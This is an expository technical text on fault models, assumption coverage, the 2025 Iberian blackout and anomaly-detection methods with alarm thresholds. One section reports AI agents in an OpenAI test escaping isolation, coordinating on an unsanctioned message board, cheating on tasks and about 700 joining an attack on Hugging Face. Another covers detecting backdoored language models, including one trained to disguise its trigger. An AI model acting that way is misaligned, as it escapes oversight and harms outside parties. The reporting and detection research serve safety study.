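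Spain's operating rules require the grid to survive any single failure (N-1), which is a cut-off order of one in the terms used above. Red Eléctrica (2026), the Spanish grid operator, points out that, according to the final report, all analyses for that day showed that the grid met the security criteria. It counts at least nine incorrect disconnections of generators, or "N-9". Red Eléctrica has an interest in stressing this number because it has had to defend its own conduct.

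The number of failures is only part of the explanation. Rouco (2026), in *The blackout of the Iberian Peninsula on April 28, 2025*, cites Spanish rules that also require the grid to withstand a loss of 3,000 megawatts of generation after a short circuit. The three large losses in ENTSO-E's briefing total 2,010 megawatts, which is within that limit, but the rule covers lost power, and the lost absorption of reactive power caused the damage. Albustami and Taha explain that the usual real-time check calculates voltages on the main transmission grid after the grid has settled. Many of the protective relays measured voltage elsewhere, inside the plants or behind their transformers, and reacted within moments. Such a check could have covered every possible group of nine failures among 1,000 generators, more than $10^{21}$ in all, without calculating the voltages that made the relays act.

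Red Eléctrica's daily calculations also always assumed that every generator met its obligations, according to the operator's *The SO presents its report* (2025). Conventional power stations, such as gas and nuclear plants, had to help control the voltage, but the rules required them to do so in only 75% of the five-minute samples in each hour. Some stations didn't meet even that requirement. Expected and actual reactive power had also differed before 28 April, according to Enlit's summary of the final report. A generator that absorbs too little reactive power may show no sign of a fault, so a list of equipment failures would probably not include this problem.

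Some measures operators took against one problem made another worse. Shortly after noon, voltage and power began to oscillate across the grid. Operators followed an agreed procedure, connecting more lines and reducing exports to France. ENTSO-E considers that these measures damped the oscillations, but they also raised the voltage. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors, devices that lower voltage by absorbing reactive power, because the oscillations had temporarily lowered the voltage. By 12:32 only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use, and staff had to switch the rest on by hand, which took too long. Automatic defences then disconnected customers to balance supply and demand. This couldn't stop an overvoltage, and EPRI thinks it may have made the overvoltage worse.

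Even the official definition of a voltage violation excluded the overvoltage in Spain. Voltage stayed more than 10% above nominal for 16 seconds, but the European scale for classifying incidents counts only periods longer than 30 seconds, according to an extract from the final report in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026).

### Warnings before the blackout

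There had been several warnings before the blackout, which Red Eléctrica (2026) correctly calls unprecedented but also calls unforeseeable. Six days earlier, on 22 April, the voltage in south-western Spain rose by about 20 kilovolts in less than two minutes and passed the legal limit of 435 kilovolts, and protective devices disconnected some grid users. Because of that event and another on 24 April, EPRI calls rapid voltage changes "a known risk". According to a Spanish government committee quoted by Rouco, companies had reported to it similar episodes on 31 January and 19 March.

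Another sign came on the morning of the blackout, between 11:04 and 11:09, when the voltage at some substations rose by about 30 kilovolts and transformers supplying the railway disconnected. Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025) describes this as a possible "prelude" to what happened later at other substations. In the same document, the operator maintains that there was no sign at noon that would have let anyone predict what followed.

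Red Eléctrica had already identified a weakness in the rules, which did not require renewable plants to control voltage, and was waiting for regulators to approve a change, according to UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026). After an incident in 2021 cut the peninsula off from the rest of the European grid for about an hour, ACER's *Final report on the power system separation of Iberia from Continental Europe* (2022) stressed that generators on local distribution networks must not disconnect. In 2025, the loss of small rooftop solar systems helped push up the voltage.

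The companies involved still disagree about who should have acted. Red Eléctrica blames generators that disconnected too early or absorbed too little reactive power. Rouco blames a shortage of conventional generators in the south and centre. In Rouco's simulation, the grid could lose 1,268 megawatts of generation before collapsing, but could have lost 2,758 megawatts with the generators that ran two days later. The power companies Endesa and Iberdrola commissioned Rouco's study and also paid for EPRI's review. In both explanations, the underlying problem was too little active control of the voltage, which people already knew was a weak point.

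Albustami and Taha conclude that the blackout's minute-by-minute course would have been hard to predict, but that its mechanism was visible in advance. They support this with a screening method, which they tested on a simulated grid with the same weaknesses. It flagged the drop in renewable output that started the simulated blackout, along with 45 of 73 other events. However, they designed the method after the real blackout, when they knew what to look for, and it examines only the events that somebody lists. The result therefore shows that engineers could have modelled the danger, but not that they would have thought to do so.

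### AI agents that did not stay isolated

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, through a cybersecurity test. It intended each agent to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had to rely on other AI agents to read much of the evidence, and warns that these agents are often unreliable.

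As far as METR understands, no component had to malfunction for the agents to find each other. They all used a shared service that was not designed to keep users apart. The test's developers had also unintentionally included some impossible tasks, and the agents that looked for ways to cheat usually had one of these. A list of failures for each component would have included neither the gap in isolation nor the faulty tasks.

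Once the agents could communicate, they no longer misbehaved independently. Some ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk to gather information for the rest, and together they achieved things that METR thinks no single agent could have. This matters for any fault model that limits the number of faulty components, because a limit of ten misbehaving agents might be reasonable if each agent works alone, but not if one agent can recruit hundreds of others.

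There had been warnings in this case too. OpenAI had had earlier incidents during training, which METR did not investigate. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had recently documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, and that agents at Anthropic had escaped their test environments to cheat. Yet one of the investigators titled an essay about the case *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Even a specialist who knew that agents sometimes cheat was evidently not prepared for hundreds of them doing it together.

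### Assumption coverage

In 1992 David Powell, a researcher in fault-tolerant computing, proposed a measure of how far a fault model can be trusted. Assumption coverage is the probability that the model's assumptions hold in the real system. For a single fault, it is the probability that the fault is one the model allows. If $X$ stands for the assumptions, then

$$\Pr(\text{safe}) \;\ge\; \Pr(\text{safe} \mid X) \times \Pr(X).$$

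A proof can raise the first factor to 1, but it gives no information about the second, the assumption coverage. The left side can be larger than the right because a system sometimes happens to survive a fault outside the model.

A broader fault model has at least as much coverage as any narrower model it contains, but it may require more hardware, and more hardware means more failures. If a drone's design assumes that a failed flight computer goes silent, two computers are enough to tolerate one failure, because the second takes over. If the design allows for a failed computer sending anything at all, tolerating one failure without signed messages takes four computers, as Lamport, Shostak and Pease proved.

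Let $c$ be the share of failures in which the computer really does go silent. The two-computer design fails if both computers go silent, or if either one sends false commands, so

$$P_2 \approx p^2 + 2p(1-c).$$

The four-computer design fails if any two of its computers fail. There are six possible pairs, so $P_4 \approx 6p^2$.

| Share of failures that are silent | Two computers fail | Four computers fail |
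|---|---|---|
| 99% | $2.1 \times 10^{-5}$ | $6 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| 99.75% | $6 \times 10^{-6}$ | $6 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| 99.99% | $1.2 \times 10^{-6}$ | $6 \times 10^{-6}$ |

If 99% of failures are silent, the broader fault model makes the drone more than three times safer. If 99.99% are silent, it makes the drone five times more likely to fail, because the extra computers mostly protect against failures that aren't silent, which are very rare.

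### Why testing cannot close the gap

To choose between these designs, the engineers need to know whether more or less than 99.75% of failures are silent. If they have seen $N$ failures and all were silent, the share of other failures could still be as high as about $3/N$ at 95% confidence. Showing that 99.99% are silent would therefore take about 30,000 failures with no false commands. They could inject 30,000 faults in a laboratory, but those faults would come from their own list, so the result would be little evidence about unlisted ones.

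The same limit applies to hours of operation. If a system fails at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the probability of no failure in $N$ hours is $e^{-\lambda N}$. A rate is hard to reconcile with a clean record if it would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. Setting the probability to 0.05 gives

$$\lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

3,000 hours without a failure support only the claim that the drone fails less than once in 1,000 hours. Civil aviation's usual target for catastrophic failures is fewer than one per billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or 1,000 aircraft flying non-stop for about 340 years.

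Popov and Strigini note that people usually have to judge a critical system before they can observe it for long enough. Engineers can try to avoid this problem by testing components separately and multiplying their failure probabilities, but Popov and Strigini warn against assuming that redundant components fail independently. Other evidence, such as a proof, can support a claim of a lower failure rate than testing can, but that claim then depends on the proof's assumptions, including its fault model.

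Rouco lists serious incidents on Spain's grid in 1977, 1987 and 1994, none of which became a total blackout. Even if nothing had changed between 1977 and April 2025, nearly 48 years without a total blackout would only have shown, at 95% confidence, that such blackouts happen less than about once in 16 years. But most of those years came before solar power supplied much of Spain's electricity, so they provided little evidence about how a grid with many solar plants would respond to high voltage. The 95% estimate assumes that the system and its surroundings stay the same, and for a drone a software update is enough to break that assumption.

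When testers release software without having run every part of it, they are also assuming that the remaining cases cannot occur or almost never do, as *Validating Models and Assumptions* points out. In aviation, developers may have to justify that assumption for each piece of code. Elsewhere, a target such as 90% coverage can hide the assumption.

### How many hazards analysts miss

Nobody can measure directly what share of all hazards an analysis misses, because that would require a complete list to compare it with. The best alternative is to compare different lists. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, identified and compared eleven sets of failure modes for digital safety systems. So many sets for one kind of system suggest that specialists had not settled on a standard list. But the comparison cannot give a miss rate, since all eleven sets could omit the same failure mode.

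Two teams working separately can at least estimate how many hazards they have both missed. Suppose one team finds 40 hazards, the other finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The first team found two-thirds of the second team's hazards. If it also found two-thirds of all hazards, there are 60 in total. Together the teams found 50, so about 10 are still missing. This works only if the hazards one team misses are unrelated to those the other misses. Engineers with similar training who read the same manuals tend to overlook the same things, which increases the overlap between their lists and makes the estimate too low.

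Analysts may also think of a hazard and then reject it. In *Murphy Was an Optimist*, a presentation on critical computer systems, Kevin Driscoll warns that designers dismiss failure modes as "not credible" even when those failures can occur far more often than the requirements allow. A second team with the same idea of what is credible would probably reject the same hazards.

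## How a detector learns normal behaviour

An anomaly detector can measure departures from normal behaviour in several ways, and the faults it misses depend on which one it uses.

### From recordings to a score

Before engineers fit a model to their recordings of normal runs, they decide what counts as one observation. It may be a single set of sensor readings, or several consecutive sets if the detector should learn how readings change. They also scale the measurements so that a pressure in the thousands doesn't outweigh a temperature in the tens. They then fit the model to most of the recordings and compute scores for the rest to see how high the score gets when nothing is wrong, which they need to know to choose an alarm threshold.

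Test runs are a convenient source of recordings. In *Thread Homeostasis*, Alsharnouby and Somayaji (2019) built a detector that learned the usual sequences of messages between parts of a self-driving car platform's software during verification testing. They used these tests because safety-critical software is tested extensively anyway. The detector used about 1.2% of the processor's time. But if the testers leave out some harmless situation, the detector will flag it as anomalous, as it would a fault.

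### Prediction errors

A detector can predict the next observation and compare the prediction with what arrives. If $g$ is the learned predictor, $h_t$ the recent history of readings and commands, and $x_{t+1}$ the next observation, the score is

$$s_{t+1} = \lVert x_{t+1} - g(h_t) \rVert.$$

Suppose a drone at 66 metres is descending at 2 metres per second and reads its altimeter ten times a second. The predictor expects the next reading to be 65.8 metres. The score is the difference between the actual reading and the prediction, so a reading of 65.7 scores 0.1 and a reading of zero scores 65.8, whatever the cause. With camera images, the same comparison would involve millions of pixels, so in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) compress the images first and measure the error in the compressed form.

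This kind of detector can miss slow faults. If the altimeter drifts by 1 centimetre per reading and its ordinary noise is 5 centimetres, the score hardly changes, because each prediction starts from readings that already contain the drift. After 100 seconds the altimeter is wrong by 10 metres.

### Distance from normal data

Another approach is to measure how far an observation lies from the normal ones. The Mahalanobis distance does this while taking into account which measurements usually move together:

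$$D(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average normal observation, and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ records how much each measurement varies and how closely it follows the others. For two sensors, let $a$ and $b$ be their distances from average in standard deviations, and $\rho$ the correlation between them. The formula becomes

$$D^2 = \frac{a^2 - 2\rho ab + b^2}{1-\rho^2}.$$

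Suppose a cruising drone's barometer and lidar both average 60 metres, with a standard deviation of 2 metres and a correlation of 0.98. If both read 62, then $a = b = 1$ and the distance is about 1. If the barometer reads 62 and the lidar 58, then $a = 1$, $b = -1$ and the distance is 10. Neither reading is unusual on its own, since about a third of normal readings lie further from the average, but the two sensors almost never differ by 4 metres. When both read 66, a rare altitude, the distance is only about 3.

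The formula assumes that normal data cluster around one centre. Suppose the drone spends half its time cruising at 60 metres and half hovering at 4 metres to drop packages. Its average height is 32 metres, so a drone stuck at 32 metres gets a lower anomaly score than one flying normally.

NASA's Inductive Monitoring System avoids this problem by learning many clusters. *Inductive System Health Monitoring with Statistical Metrics* (Iverson, 2005) describes each cluster as a box with a lowest and highest value for every measurement. During training, the software compares each observation with the nearest box. If the observation lies outside the box but within a chosen distance, the software expands the box to include it. If it lies further away, the software starts a new box. In operation, the software scores each observation based on its distance to the nearest box.

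Iverson applied the system to the last flight of the space shuttle Columbia, which broke up on re-entry in 2003. He trained it on wing temperatures from ten earlier Columbia launches. About 82 seconds into the final launch, a piece of insulating foam hit the left wing and damaged its heat protection. Shortly afterwards, the left wing's score began to climb and reached nearly three times the right wing's. Mission controllers saw no sign of the damage in their data until re-entry, about seven minutes before the shuttle was destroyed.

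This is good evidence that a detector can pick up damage that nobody described to it. However, Iverson did the analysis after the accident, when he knew to look at the left wing, and ten flights are too few to tell how often the system would have raised a false alarm. Controllers also couldn't have told from the score whether the wing had a hole or a faulty thermometer.

### Reconstruction error and density

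An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an observation into fewer numbers and then tries to rebuild the original. It learns to do this well for normal data, so a poor reconstruction suggests an anomaly. If $e$ compresses and $d$ rebuilds, the score is

$$s(x) = \lVert x - d(e(x)) \rVert^2.$$

A simple autoencoder for the drone's two altimeters could keep only their average and use it to rebuild both readings. It turns 62 and 58 into 60 and 60, a total squared error of 8, and rebuilds any two equal readings perfectly. So if both altimeters read zero at 66 metres, the error is zero, even though the pair's Mahalanobis distance is about 30. Real autoencoders are more complicated but can fail in the same way, because they learn how measurements relate to each other, and faulty measurements may relate in the same way.

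Density models estimate how probable each observation is and use $s(x) = -\log p(x)$ as the anomaly score. Some are normalising flows, which learn a reversible transformation $f$ that turns normal data into standard bell-curve noise. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) trains a flow only on successful robot runs. It uses $\lVert f(x) \rVert^2$ as the score because the full density includes a term that is hard to estimate when observations contain many numbers.

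Ward and colleagues point out that density models sometimes rate anomalous data as highly probable, and that flows trained on images tend to learn how neighbouring pixels relate instead of what the picture shows. Sensor readings can cause a similar problem. Suppose a system has 1,000 independent measurements, each with an average of 0 and bell-curve noise with a standard deviation of 1. Leaving out a constant, the anomaly score is half the sum of their squares, which is about 500 in normal operation. If every sensor freezes at its average value, the score drops to 0, the most normal score possible. Engineers can guard against this by treating very low scores as suspicious too.

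### Disagreement within an ensemble

An observation can be hard to predict because the process is random, as with gusts of wind, or because the model has seen too few similar situations. Either can cause a large prediction error, but only the second suggests that something new is happening.

An ensemble helps to separate the two. Engineers train several models on the same recordings, starting each from different random weights. For an input $x$, model $k$ predicts an average $\mu_k(x)$ and a variance $\sigma_k^2(x)$. With $K$ models whose averages have the mean $\bar\mu(x)$, the combined variance is

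$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \sigma_k^2(x)}_{\text{noise}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \bigl(\mu_k(x)-\bar\mu(x)\bigr)^2}_{\text{disagreement}}.$$

The detector uses only the disagreement between models. Suppose that gusts over the sea move a drone up and down with a standard deviation of half a metre. Five models trained on thousands of flights there all predict an altitude of about 60 metres with a variance of 0.25, so the noise term is 0.25 and the disagreement is close to zero. Over a desert, which was not in their training data, the models might predict 58, 59, 60, 61 and 62 metres, a disagreement (variance) of 2. Recording more flights can reduce the disagreement but not the noise from gusts.

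But the models in an ensemble learn from the same data and usually have the same design, so they may all make the same mistake on an unfamiliar input and agree on it. Ensembles also need more computation, because engineers have to train and run several models. Xu and colleagues test random network distillation, which needs less. It trains a network $f$ to match the outputs of a fixed network $f_T$, which has random weights, on normal data. The score is $\lVert f_T(x) - f(x) \rVert^2$. Since $f_T$ always gives the same output for the same input, the training targets contain no noise, and a large error mostly means that $f$ was not trained on similar inputs.

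### Looking inside a neural network

When the system is itself a neural network, engineers can also monitor its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. In 2022, the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposed looking for outputs that a network produces for an unusual reason. In its main example, a network predicts what security cameras will show in a vault that contains a diamond. Normally the cameras show a diamond because one is there. If a thief swaps it for a perfect fake, the pictures stay the same, so a detector that checks only the pictures will miss the swap. However, the network may reach its prediction differently, because it has to account for the theft. The paper proposed finding an explanation of the network's normal behaviour and checking whether it still holds for each new input. The center did not yet have an adequate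 definition of "explanation", and most experiments have used statistics instead.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained language models to answer correctly when a prompt mentioned one group of names and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it mentioned another. Their detectors learned from easy questions with correct answers, then had to recognise the faulty rule on harder questions with new names. The researchers measured success by AUROC, the probability that a random anomalous case scores higher than a random normal one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

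The detector based on the Mahalanobis distance of the activations scored an average of 0.82 on Mistral 7B and 0.74 on Llama 3.1 8B. The best detectors were perfect or nearly perfect on arithmetic. On questions about city populations, the average over all detectors was 0.91 on Mistral but 0.49 on Llama, even though Llama had learned the faulty rule. No detector worked on every task and model. Combining detectors may not help much, because most of those that used activations succeeded and failed on the same tasks.

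The choice of names also affected the scores. EleutherAI's *MAD research update* reports that a detector averaged 0.95 in earlier experiments, where the prompts always used "Alice" for correct answers and "Bob" for faulty ones. That detector could have succeeded just by checking whether "Alice" was missing. Once the researchers varied the names, the best detector that had not seen the test questions averaged 0.87.

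A newer method does much better on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger in the input switches on. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) make many small random changes to a network's weights. After each change, they measure how well the network still supports its original answer to the input being tested, and how well it does on a set of trusted examples. If the input relies on the same internal mechanisms as the trusted examples, each change should either help both or harm both. A low correlation between the two measurements therefore suggests an anomaly.

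They compared this with four detectors that use activations, on versions of the language model Gemma 2 2B that they had trained to respond with abuse to a trigger:

| Backdoor | Best activation detector (AUROC) | Keenan and colleagues (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed tag in the prompt | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| A biography of a software engineer | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| A trigger whose activations the model learned to disguise | 0.910 | 1.000 |

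The last row is less conclusive than it looks, because the model had learned to evade detectors that use activations, but not this one. The method needs far more computation, so Keenan and colleagues suggest starting with a less demanding detector and using theirs to confirm its findings. It also needs trusted examples in which the network gives the right answer for the right reason, which is hard to check when nobody can fully explain how the network works.

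The new executive director of the Alignment Research Center is much less optimistic about current methods. In *Returning to ARC*, the director gives the center about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI overtakes its researchers, and writes that when a model fails, there is no way to tell from its activations that something has gone wrong. That claim is too strong for simple backdoors, which even the activation detectors often found. But researchers study backdoors because they can't reliably obtain models that deceive people of their own accord, so these results may not carry over to such models.

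### Learned invariants

An invariant is a condition that always holds while a system works properly. For example, the water level in a tank can rise only if more water flows in than out. Engineers can write down simple invariants themselves, but a large plant has too many interacting parts for them to find every useful one.

In *Learning from Mutants*, Chen, Poskitt and Sun (2018) tried to learn an invariant automatically, using a simulator of SWaT, a small working water treatment plant in Singapore. Six controllers run the plant, and the simulator tracks the water levels in five tanks. The researchers simulated 30 minutes of normal operation from each of 20 starting combinations of tank levels.

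They also needed examples of abnormal operation, so they borrowed a technique from software testing and made "mutants", copies of the control software with one small random change, such as "and" replaced by "or". Only 91 of the 700 mutants made the tank levels behave differently from normal.

Each example consisted of the five levels at one moment and again 250 milliseconds later. For every example from a mutant, the researchers ran the original software from the same starting levels and kept the example only if the results differed. Otherwise they would have labelled some normal behaviour as abnormal.

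They then trained a support vector machine, a program that looks for a boundary between two groups of examples. Its decision depends on the sign of

$$F(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i\, e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_i \rVert^2} + b,$$

where $x_i$ are training examples, $y_i$ is $+1$ for normal and $-1$ for abnormal ones, and training sets the weights $\alpha_i$ and the constant $b$. The constant $\gamma$ determines how quickly an example's influence fades with distance. On examples it had not seen, the program recognised 99.3% of the normal ones and 82.8% of the abnormal ones. If it checked the plant four times a second and raised an alarm for every example it considered abnormal, the remaining 0.7% would cause about 2,500 false alarms a day.

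Chen and colleagues used statistical model checking to test whether the boundary was an invariant. They simulated normal operation from new starting levels and drew random examples until they had enough evidence to decide whether the program labelled normal behaviour correctly more than 91.04% of the time. The program passed all five tests. This is much weaker than proving an invariant in the usual sense, which no normal state may violate. They note that a program that labels everything normal would also pass, so they had to test separately whether theirs could detect attacks.

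The program detected 47 of 55 attacks, or 85%. It detected all 15 in which an attacker altered signals on the plant's network. In two of these, the attacker changed a reported tank level by only 1 millimetre per second, and the program reacted reliably only once the false level had made a controller switch a valve or pump. The other 40 attacks were new mutants, of which it detected 32. The eight it missed had little effect on the tank levels.

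The mutations are themselves a fault model, since the abnormal examples all came from six kinds of change to the control software, made one at a time. The 40 new mutants were made the same way, so they show only that the detector can recognise new faults of a kind it has already seen. The network attacks are better evidence about unlisted faults. But when an attacker falsified a sensor reading, the controller received the false value while the detector received the true one, which may not be possible in a real plant.

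If a fault unlike any mutant, such as a burst tank, produces a state far from every training example, the exponential terms in the formula shrink towards zero and only $b$ is left. The program therefore gives the same verdict on all very unfamiliar states, and that verdict may be "normal". A detector that measures distance from normal data would give such states a high anomaly score.

A short list of faults can be misleading. In *Towards Learning and Verifying Invariants of Cyber-Physical Systems by Code Mutation*, Chen, Poskitt and Sun (2016) used six mutants and three sets of starting levels, and found a simple linear rule that was 98.4% accurate. In the 2018 study, which used far more mutants and starting levels, the best linear rule was only 63% accurate.

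Later work has moved from the simulator to a real plant. *Code Integrity Attestation for PLCs using Black Box Neural Network Predictions* (2021) describes neural networks that predict the commands the controllers should send to the valves and pumps. Comparing these predictions with the actual commands on the SWaT plant detected all 120 attacks that changed the control software. This test, too, covers only one kind of fault.

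*INVARLLM* (Abshari, Shi and colleagues, 2024) finds invariants without examples of faults. A language model reads the plant's technical documents and suggests which measurements should depend on each other, and the researchers discard suggestions that don't fit recorded data. Their detector found 29 attacks in recordings from SWaT and 13 in recordings from a water distribution network, without a false alarm. The original SWaT benchmark contained 36 attacks, so the detector probably missed some.

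### Unusual and unsafe

All of these detectors measure how unusual an observation is, but operators want to know whether it is dangerous. Let $L$ be the set of states to which a detector gives a low score, and $U$ the set of unsafe states. The absence of an alarm means that the system is safe only if $L$ and $U$ have no state in common. Training on normal data does not ensure this, because it does not teach the detector which states are unsafe.

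Many unusual situations are harmless. Xu and colleagues trained a robot to wipe up spills with white and grey towels, and it could still clean up a spill when they gave it a green one. Engineers can reduce false alarms from such harmless changes by recording more varied runs or leaving colour out of the observation, but a detector without colour data may miss a fault that shows up only in colour.

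A dangerous situation can also look ordinary. When the two MK30 drones flew towards the crane in Arizona, their altitude, speed and motor data may have looked like those of any other delivery. A detector could have reacted only if its observations included the crane, for example through a camera or a measured distance to the nearest obstacle. It would also have needed to learn from recordings in which drones normally kept their distance from such obstacles.

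Training recordings can also include dangerous conditions. In the months before the Iberian blackout, some Spanish power stations absorbed less reactive power than the grid operator's calculations assumed, and the grid kept running. A detector trained on data from those months would have learned that this shortfall was normal.

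## Alarm thresholds and the limits of their guarantees

Conformal prediction sets a detector's alarm threshold from recordings of normal runs, with a proven limit on the false alarm rate (the share of healthy runs that trigger an alarm). This limit holds whatever the shape of the distribution of the detector's scores. But the method gives no such limit on the miss rate (the share of faulty runs that trigger no alarm), and several theorems show that no method can provide one without assuming something about the faults.

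### Setting a threshold from normal runs

Engineers set aside $N$ normal runs that they didn't use for training, because a detector tends to give lower scores to runs it has already seen. They compute one score for each run and sort the scores from lowest to highest. If $a$ is the false alarm rate they will accept, the threshold is the score with rank

$$k = \lceil (1-a)(N+1) \rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 runs and $a = 0.05$, the threshold is the 95th smallest score.

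To see why this works, add the score of one new normal run, which makes 100 scores. If nothing distinguishes the new run from the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top five, so the probability of a false alarm is 5%. In general, if no two scores are equal, the probability is

$$1 - \frac{k}{N+1} \le a.$$

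The argument uses only the order of the scores, so it works for any anomaly score, good or bad.

The number of runs limits how low $a$ can go. With 99 runs and $a = 0.01$, the threshold is the highest recorded score. For any smaller $a$, the formula requires a 100th score, which doesn't exist. Only an infinite threshold then guarantees the false alarm limit, and with that threshold the detector never raises an alarm. Guaranteeing at most one false alarm in 10,000 flights with a finite threshold requires at least 9,999 normal flights.

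Adding 1 to $N$ matters when there are few runs. With ten runs and $a = 0.1$, the formula selects the highest score, and the false alarm rate is 1 in 11, or 9%. Without the added 1, it selects the second-highest score. Although 90% of the recorded scores are no higher than this, a new run exceeds it with probability 2 in 11, or 18%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) omits the added 1 in its robot failure detector and therefore treats the error rate as approximate.

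The limit also holds only on average over the sets of calibration runs that engineers might have recorded. For one particular set, the share of normal runs below the threshold follows a beta distribution, as Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) note in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*. With 99 runs and $a = 0.05$, about one set in 40 produces a detector whose true false alarm rate is above 10%, and engineers with a single set can't tell whether theirs is one of these.

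### One score for a whole run

A drone that flies for ten minutes and reads its sensors ten times a second makes 6,000 observations. Engineers can't treat these as 6,000 independent calibration scores, because a gust that raises one score usually raises the next few as well. Limiting the false-alarm rate per observation would also be of little use, because if 1% of normal observations exceeded the threshold, an average healthy flight would produce 60 alarms. The guarantee in *SentryVLA* (2026), which scores a robot's possible actions, likewise applies to one sampled action and doesn't extend to a whole run.

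Engineers therefore reduce each run to one number, usually its highest score:

$$S_i = \max_t s_{i,t}.$$

The detector raises an alarm during a run exactly when the run's maximum score, $S_i$, exceeds the threshold, so a limit on $S_i$ covers the whole run. Ward and colleagues use the maximum because entire runs can be comparable even when successive moments within them are not.

The detector in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) instead keeps a running total of how much a robot's planned movements change from one decision to the next. The total can never fall, so its final value is its highest. Agia proves that a threshold calibrated on the final totals of successful runs limits the probability of a false alarm at any point in a new successful run.

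A constant threshold has to be higher than the normal scores in every phase of a run. Suppose a drone's score is normally about 8 during take-off and 2 while cruising, and rarely rises more than 1 above these values. The threshold must then be about 9, so a fault that raises the cruising score to 6 goes unnoticed.

Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* by letting the threshold change over time. They divide the calibration runs into two parts, and use one part to compute the average score $\mu_t$ at each time $t$ and the other to decide how far above the average the threshold should be. In the simplest version, engineers find the largest deviation in each run of the second part,

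$$D_i = \max_t\,(s_{i,t} - \mu_t),$$

apply the ranking rule to these deviations to get a margin $h$, and set the threshold at $\mu_t + h$. In the example, this gives about 9 during take-off and 3 while cruising, which is low enough to catch the fault. The two parts have to be separate because runs lie closer to an average computed from themselves than new runs do. The method in *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) also widens the margin at times, and in parts of the camera image, where normal scores vary more.

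A threshold that varies with elapsed time works best when all runs follow a similar schedule. If a drone flew an unusually long route, the threshold would switch to its landing values while the drone was still cruising.

### When conditions change

The ranking argument requires the calibration runs and the new run to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of their scores is equally likely. Runs recorded independently under the same conditions are exchangeable. Ward and colleagues list several things that break exchangeability, including worn hardware, drifting sensors, and changes in the environment or operator behavior. If engineers calibrate a detector on 99 flights in Oregon and then fly in Arizona, desert dust could set off an alarm on every healthy flight without contradicting the proof.

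*Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) cites a proof by Oliveira and colleagues that conformal thresholds still work for many kinds of data whose observations depend on one another, though with a weaker guarantee.

Engineers can also let the threshold adjust itself during operation. Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, analyses a common rule of this kind. Let $q_t$ be the threshold at step $t$, and let $e_t$ be 1 if the detector raises an alarm at that step and 0 otherwise. The next threshold is

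$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \eta\,(e_t - a).$$

Each alarm raises the threshold by $\eta(1-a)$ and each quiet step lowers it by $\eta a$, where $a$ is the target alarm rate per observation, not per run. As long as the threshold stays within some fixed range, the long-run alarm rate settles at $a$, because any other rate would push the threshold up or down indefinitely. This result does not require the observations to be exchangeable.

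The alarm rate also settles at $a$ when the system has a fault. A fault that permanently raises the score by $\delta$ causes about $\delta/\eta$ extra alarms, and then the rate returns to normal. With $\eta = 0.05$, a fault that raises the score by 2 causes about 40 extra alarms, however long it lasts. A slow fault is even harder to notice. In one of Atarmla's simulations, with a normal alarm rate of 10%, a fault grew gradually to eight times the standard deviation of the noise, and the rate never rose above 14%. A sudden fault half that size raised the rate to 26%.

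Atarmla also proves a limit that applies to every detector. Suppose a detector must tolerate altimeter drift of up to 1 centimetre a minute in either direction. If the altimeter is drifting down at that speed and a fault adds an upward drift of 2 centimetres a minute, the readings look exactly like those of a healthy altimeter drifting up. The detector therefore can't raise alarms more often for the faulty altimeter than for the healthy one. A fault that develops at up to twice the tolerated speed can escape detection, no matter how large the error eventually becomes. This is a worst case, since the fault stays hidden only if there is an ordinary drift in the opposite direction. If such drifts are rare, a detector may still catch most slow faults.

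### No matching limit on misses

The calibration used only normal runs, so the calculation contains no information about how a faulty run would score. A detector that ignored its sensors and gave each run a random score would meet a 5% limit on false alarms but miss 95% of faults.

Some ways of reducing false alarms make misses more likely. Römer and colleagues raise an alarm only if a robot's observations are unfamiliar and its planned actions are unusually uncertain. The two conditions can't hold together more often than either one holds, so the limit on false alarms still applies. They chose this rule because robots can often cope with unfamiliar observations, but a robot that confidently does the wrong thing won't trigger the alarm.

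*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains its detector on both successful and failed robot runs, which should help the detector tell them apart. But it calibrates the threshold on successful runs only, so again the guarantee covers only false alarms.

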